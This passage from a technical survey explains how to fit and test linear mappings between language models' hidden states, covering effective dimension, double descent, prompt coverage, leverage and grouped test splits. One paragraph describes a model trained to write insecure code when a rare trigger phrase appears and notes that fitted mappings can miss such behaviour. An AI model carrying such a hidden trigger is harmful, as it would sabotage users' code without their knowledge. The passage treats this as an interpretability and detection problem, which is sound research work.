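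Command-V tolerates missing directions better than the count of unknowns suggests because of how it uses its converters. It only adds to the recipient's state, so the unseen part of that state survives, although the adapter cannot respond to it. Each adapter also reads only eight numbers from the donor-space state and writes along eight directions, so the converters need to get those few directions roughly right and can be wrong about most others. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the matrix.

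### Effective dimension

If the source states varied equally in all directions, 1,030 prompts would still be far too few. The span of n random states then contains, on average, a fraction n/p of a new state's squared length, and the pseudoinverse solution ignores the rest. Hastie and colleagues show that, without noise, the expected error relative to always predicting the mean is

1 − n/p = 1 − 1,030/3,072 ≈ 0.66

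so R² would be only about 0.34 even if the two models were related by an exact linear function.

Language models' hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance in the hidden states of six models, which had around 5,000 dimensions. The analysis pooled states from all layers, so these figures may partly reflect differences between layers. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) analysed single layers and found large differences between models. At the final layer, 90% of the variance lay along 1 of 1,024 directions in GPT-2 medium, 723 of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 309 of 512 in Pythia-70m.

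A common measure of this concentration is the effective dimension. Let sᵢ be the variance of the source states along the i-th principal direction, and let λ be the ridge strength per pair, which is the earlier ridge strength divided by n. The effective dimension is

d_λ = Σᵢ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ)

A direction with variance far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with variance far below λ adds almost nothing. Suppose 100 of 3,072 directions have variance 1 and the others have variance 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the effective dimension is about 120. If all 3,072 directions had variance 1, the effective dimension would be about 2,793.

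*Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) proves that such dimensions govern how many examples are needed to estimate the source covariance accurately enough. In *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (2022), the part of the error bound that comes from noise depends on d_λ, which never exceeds the width. A few hundred prompts can therefore be enough to fit the strong directions of a layer with thousands of coordinates. The rest of the bound depends on how well a matrix with small entries can approximate the true relation. Increasing λ reduces the effective dimension but increases this second part of the bound.

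Hastie and colleagues analyse a case in which the source and target both depend on a few strong directions. Twenty hidden variables determine the target, and each source coordinate is a noisy measurement of the same variables. As the source width grew beyond the number of examples, the pseudoinverse solution's error fell steadily, because the extra coordinates helped average out the noise. Language models may resemble this case for some properties of a prompt, which would explain why Command-V can transfer a tendency to refuse.

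Quemy's results suggest that the directions with the most variance are not enough to preserve a model's full output. He compressed the hidden states of six models, reconstructed them, and had each model predict the next token from the reconstructions. His best compressions needed 71 to 88% as many numbers as the full hidden state to keep perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 5% of normal. In GPT-2 small, keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269, although two directions held 90% of the variance. Pushing the final states along the eight directions with the most variance also changed the model's predictions less than pushing them equally far along random directions.

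How many directions are needed depends on what the mapping has to preserve. Quemy found that six numbers were enough to recover much of GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token. About a third of individual predictions survived compression to eight numbers, but 39%, mostly predictions of rare words, needed more than 128. These counts are upper bounds, since a better compression might need fewer numbers. They also come from a single-author preprint on compression within models. Still, a converter of rank 1,030 passes on at most 34% of the dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional state. If the Llama models resemble the six he tested, such a converter could carry a change in behaviour but would be a poor replacement for the whole state.

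### What low rank and orthogonality add

Restricting the mapping's rank does not determine it outside the span of the 1,030 source states in Command-V. This holds even though, for a rank-32 mapping, the 1,030 pairs would give more than 18 times as many equations as free parameters, because those equations restrict the mapping only within that span. The mapping can be written as W = AB, where B maps the source state to 32 numbers and A maps those numbers to a target state. If AB fits all the pairs, so does A(B + CΠ) for any 32 × 3,072 matrix C, and its rank is also at most 32. Each of the 32 rows of B can therefore change freely along all the unseen directions.

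Low rank can reduce noise in directions that the fitting set covers, but it doesn't show which source directions outside that set the target depends on. In the chess and music example, every mapping in the table has rank one, yet they give different results for the statement.

Requiring the mapping to be orthogonal adds information about unseen directions, because it fixes their lengths and the angles between them. For equal widths and an exact fit, unseen directions must also map into the part of the target space orthogonal to the fitted target states. Two independent examples in three dimensions leave one unseen direction, which an orthogonal mapping can send to either of two opposite directions. With 1,030 pairs and two models of width 3,072, any rotation or reflection of the remaining 2,042 dimensions is still possible. This leaves 2042 × 2041/2 = 2,083,861 free parameters, compared with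 about 6.3 million for an unrestricted mapping.

If the true relation is close to a rotation, this restriction can still improve the mapping in the directions that the data cover. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped models' features to a labelled set of concepts and found that orthogonal Procrustes worked better than linear regression for finding features and for steering. They fitted each mapping on 500,000 samples, so the advantage of Procrustes can't come only from a shortage of examples.

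*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested rotations between language models trained on different languages. At layer 8, the remaining error was 0.79 to 0.93 times as long as the target states, measured over the whole set. Neither an affine mapping nor a small neural network retrieved matching texts better than a rotation. Between 68 and 74% of the error lay outside the target's 50 strongest directions, which the paper takes as a sign that the error matters little to the model's function. Retrieval alone can't establish this, because Quemy's results show that a model's predictions may depend heavily on weak directions. The same error could damage next-word prediction even if it is harmless for finding a translation.

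### Why more pairs can increase the error

Without regularisation, adding pairs can make a mapping much worse. Hastie and colleagues derive the expected error for source states that vary equally in all directions, as n and p grow with a fixed ratio. Let r² be the variance of a target coordinate that the source can predict linearly, and σ² the variance that it cannot. The error on the predictable part approaches

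r²(1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n) for n < p

σ² p/(n − p) for n > p

Both expressions grow without bound as n approaches p. In a language model, σ² includes the effect of any information that the source state lacks, so it can be nonzero even without random noise.

Here is the result for a source width of 3,072, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1:

| Pairs | Expected error |
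| --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.82 |
| 1,030 | 0.77 |
| 1,536 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 8.36 |
| 3,500 | 1.44 |
| 6,144 | 0.20 |
| 33,792 | 0.02 |

Near 3,072 pairs, there are just enough equations to determine the matrix W. The source vectors in the fitting set then barely vary along some direction, and matching the unpredictable part of the target along it requires huge entries in W. With far fewer pairs, many exact fits exist, and the pseudoinverse can give one with small entries. The unpredictable parts average out when there are far more pairs.

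When the number of prompts n exceeds the width p, the result doesn't depend on how variance is distributed across directions, so concentrating the states in fewer directions doesn't reduce the peak on that side. The distribution does matter when n < p, where a concentrated source can do much better than the table suggests. If the variance is equal in all directions and σ² is at least r², the pseudoinverse solution in this range is always worse than predicting the mean.

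If Wang and colleagues had tripled their fitting set without adding a penalty, the converter from the 3B model would have moved close to the peak, though the cut-off in the pseudoinverse calculation might have reduced the peak. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak, and Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation chooses a nearly optimal penalty strength when n and p are large. The best strength can be close to zero if the target depends only on the strongest source directions, so omitting the penalty is not always a mistake. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) shows that ridge regression's error also rises sharply if its degrees of freedom, which are closely related to the effective dimension, approach n. Researchers using ridge should therefore compare n with the effective dimension as well as with the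 width.

### Why tokens count for less than prompts

Recording every token position increases the number of pairs without requiring more prompts. Fifty prompts of 100 tokens each provide 5,000 pairs, more than the width of many models. But these pairs provide less information than 5,000 separate prompts would, because positions in the same text share its topic, language, style and much of its wording.

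Each state is the sum of its prompt's average and a deviation from that average. The deviations can vary along thousands of directions, but after centring, the 50 prompt averages vary along at most 49, however long the prompts are. A property that is constant within a prompt, such as whether the request is harmful, therefore has only 50 examples in the fitting set. When every prompt begins with the same instructions, a model that processes text from left to right produces the same states for those tokens every time, so more prompts add no new data at those positions.

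A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. With m prompts of k tokens each, and a correlation of ρ between measurements from the same prompt, an average over all positions is as precise as one over

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 50 prompts of 100 tokens and ρ = 0.2, that is about 240. Longer prompts can never raise it above m/ρ, or 250 here. The correlation differs between directions, so one number can't describe a whole mapping, but the formula explains why new prompts usually help more than longer ones.

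This count of one direction per state applies to mappings fitted to paired states. Methods that average a model's derivatives get a whole matrix from each prompt, so they need a different test for whether there are enough prompts.

### Learning curves

The effective dimension depends on the model, the layer and the unknown relation between the states, so the practical way to check whether a fitting set is large enough is to plot a learning curve. The researcher sets aside a fixed group of prompts, fits the mapping on 25 of the remaining prompts, then on 50, 100, 200 and so on, and measures the error on the fixed group after each fit. If the curve will influence the size of the fitting set or any other choice, the fixed group must be separate from the prompts held out for the final test.

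For each number of prompts, the researcher should draw several random subsets and choose the ridge strength again within each one, because a fixed strength may suit one size and not another. The curve should show the mapping's error divided by the error from always predicting the mean, along with the spread between subsets. Its horizontal axis should count prompts, even if each contributes many token positions. A second curve with shuffled pairs shows how much of the apparent success comes from the method itself.

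Once the fitting set is well above the effective dimension, the error often follows a + c/n, where n is the number of prompts and a is the error with unlimited prompts. Each doubling of n then halves the gap between the error and a, so the improvement still available equals the improvement from the last doubling. For example, if two successive doublings reduce the error from 0.40 to 0.34 and then to 0.31, the error with unlimited prompts would be about 0.28. If the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, the improvement still available is about 2.4 times the last one. These estimates are rough when the curve is noisy, but they are useful for deciding whether to collect another thousand prompts.

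*Ventriloquist LLMs* includes a learning curve for a mapping from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Test loss fell quickly between 100 and 1,000 samples, then levelled off at about 0.86 to 0.87 up to 6,000 samples. Training loss rose from 1.41 at 1,000 samples to 1.54 at 6,000. Training loss normally rises as the fitting set grows, because a fixed number of parameters has to fit more examples. *Ventriloquist LLMs* attributes the rise to overfitting and settles on 4,000 samples. However, overfitting would produce a test loss well above the training loss. Here the training loss was higher, which suggests that the two were not measured in the same way.

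A plateau shows that more prompts of the same kind will not noticeably reduce the average error of this mapping with these settings. The remaining error may still be large, and it may not come from the relation being nonlinear, since too low a rank or too strong a penalty can also flatten the curve. For an unregularised mapping, the flat part may come just before the peak. In the table above, doubling the pairs from 768 to 1,536 lowers the error only from 0.82 to 0.70, and nearly doubling them again raises it to more than 8.

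Average error can also hide slow progress in directions with little variance. If 100 directions hold 97% of the target's variance, the error curve will look flat once the mapping predicts those well, even if it is still improving along thousands of others that the target uses to predict rare words. A researcher who cares about a particular behaviour or direction should plot a separate curve for it, because predicting it well may take many more prompts than the average error suggests.

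## Which prompts and behaviours the fitting set must cover

A learning curve measures the error on prompts like those in the fitting set, so it can level off at a low value while the mapping fails on other kinds of prompts. Those prompts may vary in directions in which the fitting set did not vary, or in familiar directions but over a range where the relation between source and target has a different slope. A change of slope can make the mapping fail even with a single source coordinate and unlimited examples.

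### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the source state is a single number x and the target state is x². If x takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, the slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

slope = (1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/12) = 1

intercept = 1/3 − 1 × 1/2 = −1/6

The same calculation for x between 1 and 2 gives a slope of 3 and an intercept of −13/6. At x = 2, the line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. More examples between 0 and 1 only bring that line closer to x − 1/6, so they don't reduce this error.

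| Range of x in the fitting set | Best line | R² on 0 to 1 | R² on 1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 13/6 | −14.06 | 0.99 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 2/3 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

A negative R² means the line does worse than always predicting the mean of that range. A researcher who fitted the first line and tested it on held-out values between 0 and 1 would get an R² of 0.94 and see no sign of a problem.

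*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the average output for a given input is a nonlinear function of that input. If the relation between two layers is nonlinear, two research groups using different prompts could therefore fit different mappings without either making a mistake. Buja and colleagues also point out that a curve looks straight over a narrow range, so a good linear fit on very similar prompts is weak evidence that the relation is linear. They warn that when inputs have many dimensions, comparing two sets of inputs one coordinate at a time may not reveal how the sets differ.

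If the relation is linear, the choice of prompts matters much less. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that least squares fitted on one distribution then predicts accurately on any other, provided the fitting inputs vary in every direction. The guarantee weakens as the variance in the least varied direction shrinks, and there is no guarantee if that variance is zero.

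Buja and colleagues assume that the average output for a given input is the same in every population. This may not hold for language models, because a target state can depend on information that the source state lacks. In the earlier example, topic predicted truth perfectly within the fitting set, but it may not predict truth at all among other statements. The best mapping can therefore differ between kinds of prompts, even if the relation is exactly linear within each kind.

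*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports mappings in both directions between each pair of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B), fitted on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on other neutral sentences, 0.23 to 0.47 on reviews, and 0.13 to 0.26 on questions with true or false answers. Part of the drop may come from R² itself. States from one narrow kind of text tend to lie close together, so an error of the same size lowers R² more, as it does for the line 2x − 2/3 on the range from 0 to 1.

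### What fitting sets leave out

If every fitting prompt shares a property, the constant b absorbs it. For example, if all the prompts are in English, the centred source states don't vary along the directions that separate English from French, so ridge regression maps those directions to zero. A French prompt then produces a mapped state that still carries the target model's representation of English. The same problem occurs when the fitting set leaves out a topic, or when it contains only ordinary prose and the mapping is later used on code.

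How well a mapping works can also differ between languages. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that change the language of a model's response and mapped them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The mapped vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. This may be because the fitting texts covered the languages unevenly, but the two models may also represent some languages more similarly than others.

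The fitting set needs to cover chat formatting, which is easy to overlook. Chat models wrap each message in special marker tokens that ordinary web text does not contain. These tokens have their own hidden states and affect those at later positions through attention. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses only plain text without this formatting, so its results may not hold for the same models in a conversation. Using one fixed template for every fitting prompt only partly solves this, because b then absorbs the template and the mapping may fail when the system instructions change.

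Prompt length and token position also matter. Fitting only on final tokens leaves out states from the middle of a prompt, and fitting only on single sentences leaves out states that draw on thousands of earlier tokens. The first few positions are often unusual, since the first token's state has a much larger norm than the rest in many models. Murphy and Brostow steer only from position 16 onwards. If a mapping will be used on every token of a long conversation, the fitting set needs states from early, middle and late positions.

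When a model generates a response, it also processes its own earlier output, which it can usually predict better than human writing. A fitting set of human text leaves out the states this produces. If the mapping is between two models, both must process the same text to give paired states, so the researcher has to choose which model's responses to record. Using responses from both is safer, especially if the mapped states will influence what the target model generates next.

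Behaviours with rare triggers are the hardest to cover, such as a model trained to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. If a fraction q of prompts triggers the behaviour, the chance that n random prompts include no triggering prompt is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001, that is 37% with 1,000 prompts and 5% with 3,000. Even if one or two triggering prompts appear, ridge regression shrinks the mapping's coefficients along directions with so little total variation. A researcher who knows the trigger can add prompts that contain it, but for an unknown trigger, a good overall fit gives no assurance that the mapping captures the behaviour.

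The fitting set doesn't always need examples of the behaviour. *PRISM* fits its mappings only on harmless requests and reports that they carry over directions linked to harmful tool calls. This can work if harmless requests already vary along those directions, perhaps because some requests are more sensitive than others. One can measure whether they vary in this way.

### General text or task data

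In 2026, a newcomer to interpretability compared the two kinds of fitting set directly in a solo project posted on an online forum. The project used six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and called its mappings "bridges". It tested whether a probe trained on one model could classify texts through a bridge to another. The tasks were to recognise sports news, positive film reviews and toxic statements. The project fitted one set of bridges on 10,000 general texts and the other on the task data used to train the probes.

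| Models | Task | General text | Task data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sports news | 0.713 | 0.502 |
| Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sentiment | about chance | about chance |
| Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Toxicity | 0.636 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B | Sports news | about equal | about equal |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B | Sentiment | 0.667 | 0.811 |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B | Toxicity | 0.739 | 0.770 |

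In the Llama results, as one would expect, task data helped most with sentiment, where a probe trained on the 3B model's own states scored 0.862. There was little room for improvement on sports news, where a general-text bridge of rank 128 reached 97%, close to the native probe's 98.6%.

The Gemma-to-Qwen results are harder to explain. The task data should have contained plenty of variation between sports and other news, yet the bridge fitted on them performed at chance. The task set could have been too small. If it had a few thousand texts, that number would have been close to Gemma's width of 2,304, where a weakly regularised mapping does worst. General text may then have worked better because there was more of it.

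The post also tested next-token prediction. Between the two Llama models, an unrestricted ridge bridge fitted on general text gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a predictor trained on the 3B model's own states. Limiting the rank reduced the bridge's accuracy to 51.2% at rank 256 and 19.1% at rank 4, although rank 128 had been enough to recognise sports news.

Gemma and Qwen have different tokenizers, so the project matched their tokens by spelling and kept the 500 most frequent. The ridge bridge was right 4.9% of the time. The post compares this with a ceiling of 10.3%, the rate at which the two models' predictions matched in the same context. For the top five predictions, the bridge scored 18.0% against a ceiling of 20.2%. But the predictors trained on Gemma and Qwen individually were right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time. If both had been predicting the same tokens in the same places,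 they would have agreed in at least 42% of cases. The low ceiling therefore probably reflects mismatched tokens or positions, and the 4.9% is weak evidence of how well the bridge works. When predicting only the next token's part of speech, the bridge scored 25 to 30%, against 37.8% for Qwen's own states.

This is weak evidence for any general rule. The author had been in the field for about four weeks, the transfer tests covered one pair of models from different families and one pair from the same family, and each probe was trained and tested on a single dataset. The post is inconsistent about which model's states the bridges take as input. It also reports about 75% elsewhere for a general-text bridge of rank 256 on Llama sentiment, well above the 0.667 in its comparison.

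Research on making models smaller provides a more systematic comparison. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and put a linear mapping in their place. They varied the fitting set and measured average accuracy on several benchmarks, along with perplexity on a separate text dataset (lower is better):

| Fitting set | Accuracy | Perplexity |
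| --- | --- | --- |
| No layers removed | 0.70 | 3.11 |
| 8,000 web texts | 0.58 | 25.07 |
| 8,000 instructions with responses | 0.63 | 15.90 |
| 4,000 of each | 0.63 | 15.85 |
| Mix covering 66 languages | 0.63 | 15.72 |
| 8,000 instructions with the model's own responses | 0.61 | 13.24 |

For this instruction-trained model, fitting on instruction data worked better than fitting on plain web text. Fitting on the model's own responses gave the best perplexity but slightly lower accuracy, so the best data to fit on depends on the measure. Data from the same task as the test, such as science questions, improved accuracy further. These mappings minimised the angle between mapped and true states, but fitting by least squares ranked web text, instructions and the model's own responses in the same order on both perplexity and accuracy.

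Shopkhoev and colleagues also used each dataset to choose which layers to remove, so some of the differences may come from that choice. Still, broadening coverage by replacing half of the instructions with web text did no measurable harm, perhaps because 4,000 instructions were already enough.

A mapping fitted on general text can also be worse than no mapping. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) reports that ReplaceMe mappings fitted on 256 web texts left two Qwen models less accurate than simply removing the layers did, although the mappings helped when a different rule chose the layers. The gains from the paper's own method varied by less than one point when its fitting texts were redrawn at random. This shows that the sample was large enough to represent the collection it came from, but not whether that collection covers other kinds of text.

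Steering vectors involve no fitted mapping, but studies of them suggest that the value of task data varies. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), vectors for writing styles often had quite different effects on summarising or email writing than in the setting where they were made. But *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports vectors that carried over between tasks without loss. On maths problems in several languages, the score was 77.04 with vectors made from a reading task, 76.53 with vectors made from the maths problems and 73.64 with no steering. Vectors made from general translated sentences also helped in most cases, though usually less than vectors made from task examples.

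### Building a fitting set

The researcher should first write down what the mapping is for, in enough detail to show which prompts matter. For example, "Transfer a refusal probe from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, reading the last token of English chat requests" excludes other languages and earlier token positions, but includes harmless requests, jokes, long documents with a question at the end, and requests about code.

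These kinds of prompts are the strata, and each needs its own sample. Strata often overlap, and covering every combination soon becomes impractical, since four properties with three values each have 81 combinations. Ensuring that properties don't always occur together is more important than covering every combination. If all the long prompts are also about code, the mapping can't separate the effects of length and code, just as it couldn't separate topic and truth. Translations of a prompt belong on the same side of the held-out split as the original, as in *PRISM*.

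Sampling in proportion to natural frequency gives rare strata very few examples. Researchers can instead sample those strata more heavily, or change the weights afterwards. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes weighting each example by how common it is in the intended use, divided by how common it is in the fitting set. This corrects the choice of line when the relation is nonlinear, but it increases the noise. For weights wᵢ, a rough count of the equally weighted examples that remain is

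(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If 20 of 1,000 fitting prompts are code but half of the intended prompts are code, weighting the fitting set to match the intended mix gives an effective sample size of only about 78 prompts. Weighting can't make up for a type of prompt that is missing from the fitting set.

To check coverage, the researcher runs new prompts from each stratum through the source model and measures the unseen part Πx of each state x, as before. With the states from stratum g centred on the mean of the fitting set, the coverage is

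C_g = Σₓ ‖x − Πx‖² / Σₓ ‖x‖²

It is worth computing a stratum's variance around both the fitting set's mean and the stratum's own mean, because the first includes the distance between the stratum as a whole and the fitting set, while the second includes only the variation within the stratum.

Coverage stays below 1 even for new prompts from a well-covered stratum, because each prompt adds something of its own, but their coverage provides a standard for other strata. Suppose a fitting set of 300 news articles has a coverage of 0.90 for new news articles, 0.72 for French news articles and 0.45 for code. If the mapping has to work on code, the researcher adds code prompts, chooses the ridge strength again, refits, and measures coverage on unused code prompts. The researcher repeats these steps until coverage for code is close to coverage for news or stops rising. The final test must use prompts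 that weren't used in this process.

Once there are more independent states than source dimensions, no direction is completely unseen and C_g equals 1 for every stratum. A version with the ridge strength λ avoids this:

C_g(λ) = Σₓ xᵀKx / Σₓ xᵀx, where K = XᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

Each direction now counts by the same factor, σ²/(σ² + λ), by which ridge shrinks it.

A few directions with very large variance can make both versions high. For transferring one steering vector δ, a better measure is the share of that vector in the seen directions, ‖δ − Πδ‖²/‖δ‖². This matters because *PRISM* and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* both scale mapped steering vectors to unit length, so a vector that had lost 95% of its squared length would end up as long as one that had lost nothing.

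Coverage also matters in the target model, because the outputs of a ridge mapping stay within the span of the target states used to fit it. The same share, computed on the target model's states for the new prompts, is the upper limit on how much of those states' variation the mapping could reproduce.

### Leverage

Coverage doesn't show whether a new state lies within the range of the fitting set along the directions it covers. In the x² example there is only one direction and both ranges cover it fully, yet the line for one range fails on the other. Leverage measures how far a new state lies from the fitting states, relative to how much those states vary in each direction:

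leverage(x) = 1/n + xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x = 1/n + Σᵢ (vᵢ·x)² / (σᵢ² + λ)

vᵢ is a principal direction of the fitting states, and σᵢ² is the sum of their squared coordinates along it. A small step in a direction where the fitting states barely vary adds as much leverage as a large step in a direction where they vary widely. For a state in the fitting set, the formula gives 1/n + Hᵢᵢ, the quantity from the earlier leave-one-out formula for ridge regression.

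With n values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no ridge penalty, leverage in the x² example is approximately

(1 + 12(x − 1/2)²) / n

The leverage is 1/n in the middle of the range, 4/n at its edges and 28/n at x = 2. With 10,000 examples, the leverage at x = 2 is only 0.0028, but the line still predicts 1.83. In ordinary least squares, leverage multiplied by the noise variance gives the variance of the prediction, so leverage falls as more examples reduce the estimation error. It does not directly measure approximation error. However many examples there are, the leverage at x = 2 is seven times the largest value within the fitting range, which makes this ratio a useful warning.

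A practical check is to compute leverage for new prompts of the same kinds as those in the fitting set, find the value that 95% of them stay below, and flag any prompts above it among those the mapping will be used on. Reading the flagged prompts often shows what they have in common, such as tables or quoted emails, and prompts with that feature then become a new stratum in the fitting set.

Replacing the inverse in the leverage formula with a pseudoinverse gives unseen directions zero leverage, so a completely unfamiliar state can look typical. Ridge avoids this problem because the unseen part of the state adds ‖Πx‖²/λ to the leverage. With either method, low leverage doesn't guarantee that the mapping is correct for a given state. For example, the true history statement that the topic-and-truth mapping gets wrong has ordinary leverage.

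### When a narrow fitting set is better

A broad fitting set also has drawbacks. The line fitted on the full range from 0 to 2 has an R² of 0.94 over that range, but within the lower half it predicts no better than the mean. Its squared error there is 16 times that of the line fitted on the lower half alone. Covering the upper half therefore makes the mapping worse if the true relation is curved and only the lower half matters. With a fixed number of prompts, a broader set also leaves fewer examples for the stratum of interest.

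The Llama results in the forum post suggest that a researcher who wants to transfer a sentiment probe for English film reviews may do best to fit the bridge on film reviews, but any claim based on that fit must be limited to such reviews. Sentiment accounts for much of the variation in the target states within a set of film reviews, and least squares will use any source feature that happens to correlate with it. The forum post therefore treats success with task data as the weaker test. A bridge fitted on general text is less likely to depend on coincidental correlations in the reviews, so its success is better evidence that the two models represent sentiment in corresponding ways.

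With enough prompts, it makes sense to fit both a narrow mapping (on film reviews, for example) and a broad one, and compare their predictions on new prompts from the narrow stratum. If the predictions agree closely, the broad mapping is more useful. If they differ by more than refitting on new random samples would explain, the relation between the models is probably not the same linear function across strata. The narrow mapping may still be the right one to use for film reviews, but its fit is then no evidence about how the models process anything else.

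## Testing the mapping on prompts it was not fitted to

A random split of the available prompts often leaves prompts in the fitting set that are very similar to the test prompts. This inflates the test score, because the mapping is predicting states close to those it was fitted to. A good test has to keep similar prompts on the same side of the split, and it also has to use test prompts that differ from the fitting set in ways that matter for the claim.

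### Splitting the prompts

The test has six steps:

1. Write down which prompts the mapping is for, how to score it, and what counts as a failure.
2. Group the prompts so that any two with a shared source text, template, or named person or thing are in the same group. Paraphrases and translations go with the original.
3. Assign whole groups at random to the fitting part or the final test set.
4. Choose the layer, rank and ridge strength inside the fitting part, using cross-validation that also keeps groups whole.
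5. Refit on the whole fitting part and freeze the mapping.
6. Score the mapping and its baselines on the final test set once.

A researcher who changes the mapping after seeing the final score has used the test set for fitting, and needs new prompts to test the next version.

The worst mistake is to split the data by token rather than by prompt. If a random fifth of all token positions goes into the test set, 96% of the test positions that aren't at the start or end of a prompt are next to at least one position in the fitting set.

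*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) shows how misleading this can be. It fitted mappings from GPT2-XL's hidden states to brain recordings of people reading short passages. Early and late layers predicted the recordings best under shuffled splits, which put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting and test sets, but middle layers predicted them best when the splits kept neighbouring sentences together. The two rankings of layers were strongly negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76 in two experiments). Under shuffled splits, GPT2-XL also did worse than a baseline whose features were built only to be similar for sentences within a passage and unrelated between passages.

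A subtler leak occurs when the fitting and test prompts share entities. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a model has answered a question about a scientist correctly, using several questions per scientist. It measured AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.904 when the split ignored who the questions were about. When all the questions about each scientist were kept on the same side of the split, it scored 0.765 according to the paper's table, or 0.730 according to its text. The ungrouped and grouped scores also average over different numbers of splits, so entity overlap may not explain the whole gap. But a probe of the same kind scored 0.677 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so the grouped split gave a much better estimate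 of performance on other subjects.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of paired examples, in which one passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge and a near-copy does not. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with the random split, well below chance, and 0.56 when pairs stayed together.

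Grouping doesn't always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the AUROC of probes for reasoning errors differed by at most 0.003 between grouped and ungrouped splits in all five models. Researchers can only find this out by running the grouped split, and once they have, there is little reason to report the ungrouped result.

### A ladder of tests

A clean split of one collection tests new prompts of the same kind. Stronger claims need prompts that differ from the fitting set in more ways:

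| Test prompts | What a pass supports |
| --- | --- |
| New prompts of the same kind | Estimation error is small for this kind of prompt |
| Paraphrases | The score does not depend on exact wording |
| Another dataset of similar texts | The score does not depend on how one collection was made |
| Another type of task | The mapping is not specific to the behaviour in the fitting set |
| Other languages or formats | The mapping also works for the languages and formats tested |
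| Prompts chosen to make it fail | The particular shortcut they target does not explain the score |

A mapping that passes the test at one step may still fail at an earlier one. For example, it could work on French news but fail on English paraphrases with unusual punctuation.

For the paraphrase test, the researcher rewrites each held-out prompt several times and checks whether the error stays about the same. All rewrites of one prompt count as a single independent case.

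*Ventriloquist LLMs* fitted affine mappings between the outputs of five text-embedding models on Wikipedia or film reviews, then used them for classification on four unrelated datasets. The mappings preserved most of the accuracy, and adding 64 or 128 examples from the task closed most of the remaining gap. The paper concludes that the relation is largely independent of the task, but this conclusion covers only final outputs. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, R² was lower on true-or-false questions than on neutral sentences, which suggests that mappings at other layers can be more sensitive to the data.

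A researcher without a second task can hold out one stratum at a time, fit the mapping on the rest, and test it on the held-out one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* did this with types of error, and probes trained on four types still detected the fifth.

A probe's score on its own dataset is a poor guide to which layer will do best on other data. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the probe's accuracy on its own dataset was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On claims that a model wrote while breaking its own biographies into separate facts, layer 28 did better, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.82 at layer 20.

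Prompts chosen to make the mapping fail should target a specific suspicion. For example, if the true statements in the fitting set were all about geography and the false ones all about history, the test needs true statements about history and false ones about geography. Prompts with high leverage are also useful, as are pairs that differ only in the property of interest. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* included a comparison of this last kind, limited to claims containing a year that the model had either copied from its source or replaced from memory. With this restriction, AUROC at layer 20 fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

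### Baselines

A score on any of these tests means little unless the researcher compares it with the score of a mapping made without information about the pairing and the score of the best available alternative.

An R² of 0 corresponds to predicting the mean target state, which can be the mean of the test states or of the fitting states. The test mean was not available when the mapping was fitted, while the fitting mean is what a constant mapping would have predicted. The line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 has an R² of −0.77 on the range from 1 to 2 when measured against the test mean, and 0.72 against the fitting mean. The line correctly predicts larger values in the new range, but its squared error there is greater than that from always predicting the test mean.

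When source and target have equal widths and share a coordinate system, as two layers of one model do, the researcher should also score the identity mapping, which returns its input unchanged, and a mapping that only adds the difference between the mean states. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found that neighbouring layers are related almost linearly, partly because each layer adds so little. When the earlier layer's state was subtracted, leaving only what had been added, the relation was much less linear.

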